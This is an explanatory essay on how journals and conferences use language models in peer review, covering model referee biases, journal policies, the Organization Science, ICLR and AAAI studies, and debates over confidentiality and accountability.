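People in a field share blind spots too. They read the same textbooks, and the same few specialists often referee for several journals. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are at least spread over many people with different expertise, so they partly cancel out. This holds for errors of personal taste but not for prejudices shared by a whole profession, which a model trained on that profession's papers may also have learned.

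A model's biases are easier to measure than those of human referees. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could show a model 27 versions of the same paper, whereas a human referee would have noticed the repetition. An editor who knows that a famous name adds 0.39 points can simply remove the name. But the measurement applies to one version of the model. If many journals had relied on Claude Opus and switched from version 4.6 to 5.5 in September 2026, they would all have become much stricter in the same month, and authors would have had no way of knowing why.

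## What have journals and conferences let them do?

Most journals and conferences have kept language models out of the decision to publish. Official uses range from private checks that an author can ignore to a journal whose referees are all models. Many referees also use models, with or without permission.

### Checks by authors and editors

Authors delegate the least when they check their own draft, because nobody else has to see the result. Markus Academy's *Modern AI for Economics Research* recommends running Refine before circulating or submitting a paper, and asking it for at most ten comments. It also warns that Refine often fails to read tables and figures properly, a serious limitation in empirical work, where the main result is usually in a table. According to *Draft:Refine Technologies*, a draft encyclopedia entry, one 2026 conference on economics and computation offered authors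 this kind of check before they submitted.

Several of the top five economics journals were experimenting with the same tool, Refine, according to a March 2026 *Financial Times* column by Soumaya Keynes, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, told Keynes that it found problems in at least a third of papers that had already been through referees at top journals. Golub has an interest in reporting a high figure, and a "problem" could be anything from a typo to a false theorem.

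In August, the American Economic Association (AEA) announced to members that its journals would run Refine on papers that had received a "revise and resubmit" decision or were close to one (Rousseau 2026, *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*). Editors will use it only as a technical check, not to judge a paper's importance or screen submissions in bulk. Authors will receive the comments and may ignore any they don't find useful. The Econometric Society has signed a similar agreement, according to the company announcement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

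Running the check after the first round of refereeing is sensible for a tool that raises false alarms. An editor has already decided that the paper is promising, so a wrong comment will probably waste some of the author's time but not prevent publication. Authors may still feel obliged to answer every comment if they think the editor will read the list, and in Refine's audit of published papers the list averaged about 42 issues per paper. A check at this stage also doesn't reduce the number of submissions.

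### Rules for referees

Journals disagree about whether referees may show a manuscript to a model. Under the American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy*, a report should reflect the referee's own careful reading. Referees may use AI if they disclose it in their cover letter and choose a tool guaranteed not to train on the manuscript. BioRender's tracker of journal policies listed this rule in its entry *American Economic Review* in May 2026, and the American Economic Association has the same rule at its applied economics journal. Since 23 March 2026, Review of Finance's *Policy update regarding the use of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) has let referees use models for support, but not as a substitute for their own evaluation or recommendation.

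The Academy of Management is stricter. Its referees may not upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, though they may use one to edit their own review. Elsevier has a similar rule, according to a summary by Academic Jobs. Giving a paper to a chatbot and disclosing it could therefore be allowed in economics but not in management.

The *American Economic Review* also shows referees the authors' names. A referee who uploads the manuscript may pass those names to the model, and several older models rated papers higher when a famous economist was listed as an author. A guarantee about training data doesn't prevent this bias.

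Journals can't easily enforce any of these rules. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI while reviewing. *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls hidden use "shadow AI". Editors in political science and communication have been discussing a joint response. In April 2026, Neyazi and Lawrence brought twenty of them together to talk about AI and older problems such as finding referees.

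### What happened at *Organization Science*

The best evidence on unofficial use comes from the management journal *Organization Science*. *More Versus Better*, by the journal's editors (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), examined 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 onwards. It used Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI has written. Pangram classified nearly all submissions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human, which suggests that it raises few false alarms.

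Over 30% of recent reviews show some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, accounting for each referee's habits, and found that those with more AI text were harder to read. These reviews also focused more on theory and less on data, which is a drawback for a journal that wants its referees to check the evidence.

The study measured topics by counting words such as "theory" and "sample", so it can't show whether the comments were right. It also doesn't show how good an AI review can be, since in King and Worthington's experiment a newer model with careful instructions easily beat paid experts on methods. The reviews at *Organization Science* are better evidence of what busy referees send in when nobody supervises how they use the tools.

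Reviews with more AI text didn't make rejection noticeably more or less likely. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore these reviews and rely on the other referees or their own judgement. If so, using AI saves referees time but takes up more of the editors' time.

AI has also changed what the editors receive. The 42% rise in submissions came from papers with AI-written text. World Bank's *Weekly links July 31*, by the economist David McKenzie, reads the journal's chart as showing that about a quarter of submissions now seem mostly written by AI. These papers did badly:

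| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The journal coped by recruiting volunteers. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60.

In *More Versus Better, Part III*, Organization Science's editors suggest using detectors to decide which papers need a closer look, but not to reject papers automatically. In their data, rejecting every paper the detector scored above 70% would have spared referees 144 papers, but the journal would have lost 15 that its editors wanted to see revised. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavy AI use no longer predicted the decision, so the detector may partly be picking out authors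 whose papers would have done poorly anyway.

### Feedback to reviewers at ICLR

A conference can also use a model to improve human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran in late 2024. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a program built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read it along with the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore, but it didn't propose any new criticisms.

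For example, one reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the program flagged that the paper had a table of results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected for feedback made the average review only 14 words longer, because most reviewers changed nothing. In the discussions that followed, authors' replies were 6% longer and reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer.

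Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the reviewers in this sample had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't measure the average effect. Thakkar and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to overrate long reviews.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The program was meant to make reviews clearer, not to change decisions, so this result isn't a failure. For the same reason, the program would not have pointed out a fatal error that every reviewer had missed. It also rarely corrected misunderstandings, because its designers had restricted it to comments that were certain and could be supported by a quote from the paper.

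### An extra review for 22,977 papers

In 2025 the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence went further, giving all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one AI review, labelled as such, in addition to at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. The system examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing.

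The AI reviews contained no score and no recommendation. Verma's own research suggests that leaving them out was wise. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted almost all of the papers, and the other two, including the GPT-5 model that AAAI used, accepted about two thirds.

The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate the reviews and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. They did worse on three of the nine questions: respondents thought they overemphasised minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave slightly more bad advice. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and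 20.2% did not.

These ratings may be too favourable. Only 575 responses came from authors rating an AI review, about one for every 40 papers, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. Everyone also knew which review came from a model. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score can't directly get a paper rejected.

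Committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Among them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

In written comments, respondents complained about misread equations and tables, a shallow understanding of particular fields, nitpicking, verbosity and weak judgement of the big picture. Some feared that authors would start writing for the AI, or that reviewers would gradually lose their skill. Others objected to machine reviewing on principle.

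Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The stage that looked for problems with significance found 53% of those errors, but only 45% made it into the final review. Condensing the findings into a readable report can evidently remove useful ones.

### Three AI referees and one editor

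The *Generative Economic Review* uses AI for all of its refereeing. Its first paper, the mission statement *Generative Knowledge* (May 2026), names an "Autonomous Research Agent" as the author. Three AI reviewers, called the Optimist, the Skeptic and the Neutral, assess each submission against the same seven criteria. One human editor reads their reports and decides whether to accept the paper, ask for revisions or reject it. Submission is free, and authors may submit work written by AI if they disclose it.

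The argument for this design is that journals are short of qualified referees, while a model can read a paper in minutes for pennies. The journal concedes in its statement that the panel will sometimes misjudge papers that competent human referees would have judged correctly. It aims to complement the leading journals, not replace them.

The three personas are a weak substitute for three referees. If the same model plays all of them, they probably share most of its blind spots. Their disagreements are also hard to interpret, since an optimist and a skeptic should disagree about almost any paper. Without a human specialist to ask, the editor has to work out whether each disagreement reflects the paper or just the roles.

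### The case for and against delegating more

Confidentiality is the most practical objection. Munger, Bakker and other editors in political science, communication and sociology raised it in a 2026 working paper, *Peer Review 2027*. According to *Peer Review* (2026), a machine-written review of that paper, they argue that a referee who uses a commercial model gives an unpublished manuscript to a third party without the authors' consent. They would rather have journals run open models on their own computers. The review reasonably objects that small journals may not have the money or staff for that. A contract like the AEA's with Refine is easier to arrange, but authors have to trust the company to keep its promises.

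A model is also harder to hold accountable than a human referee. If a human referee recommends rejection because of an error that isn't there, the editor can ask for an explanation and stop inviting that person. A model can produce an explanation too, but it has no reputation to lose, and someone else has to answer for the mistake. An editor who relied on the model because no specialist was available may not recognise that mistake.

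Delegation could also make human referees less careful. A reviewer who expects a model to check the statistics may not check them, although one who sees a good AI review might check more carefully. The AAAI pilot can't show which effect is larger because every paper got an AI review, leaving no control group.

The main argument for delegating reviews to language models is that human refereeing may not survive the rise in submissions. Hullman describes a "review death spiral", in which overworked referees judge papers less accurately and so increase the incentive to submit weak ones. Suppose that hurried refereeing raises a weak paper's chance of acceptance from 2% to 6%, and that AI cuts the time to write one from eight weeks to two. An author who cares only about publication count could then expect to publish twelve times as many weak papers a year. Faster machine reviews would help journals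 handle these papers but wouldn't reduce the incentive to write them.

### Four scenarios

Munger and the other editors consider four ways the system could settle:

- "Let it Rip": authors, referees and editors all use AI freely.
- "Shut It Down": nobody may use it.
- "Only Editors and Reviewers Get To Use AI": authors may not.
- "Increase AI Production, Increase Human Evaluation": authors may use AI, and people put more effort into judging the results.

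They prefer the last. Munger, in a blog post also called *Peer Review 2027*, argues that a ban on authors' use of models wouldn't last, because each author gains by breaking it and journals can rarely prove that someone did. Plagiarism is different because an editor can compare the copied text with the original. Munger therefore wants journals to invest money and prestige in human evaluation and to use models for limited tasks such as computational reproducibility checks. Submission fees, with exemptions for people who can't afford them, could discourage mass submission. Munger mentions a cap on submissions per author as a stronger option but doesn't endorse it yet.

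This plan's weakness is that referees can break the rules as easily as authors can. Referees save time by handing the work to a model, and the evidence from *Organization Science* suggests that many already do. More pay and prestige might persuade some to do the work themselves, but journals would have to offer much more of both.

King and Worthington's results also challenge the plan. If a model gives authors better advice than a paid expert does, it seems wasteful to have scarce referees write that advice. But the study concerned advice on drafts, so it supports machine reviews before submission much more than machine decisions. Munger's group could accept such reviews without accepting machine decisions.

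### Did published papers become more correct?

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these uses reduced the number of errors in published papers. The ICLR experiment measured revisions, discussion and acceptance rates. AAAI collected opinions and tested its system on planted errors. The AEA reports that authors in its pilot overwhelmingly favoured using Refine to find technical mistakes, but its announcement doesn't give the number they corrected. The *Generative Economic Review* reports pilot data on speed, cost and how often its personas agree.

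The AEA is well placed to find out. It could run Refine on a random half of the papers it invites authors to revise, then have specialists look for errors in the final versions without knowing which papers Refine had checked. If 10% of the unchecked papers had a grave error and the check halved that rate, the trial would need about 430 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial could be shorter if it also counted smaller confirmed errors, which are much more common.
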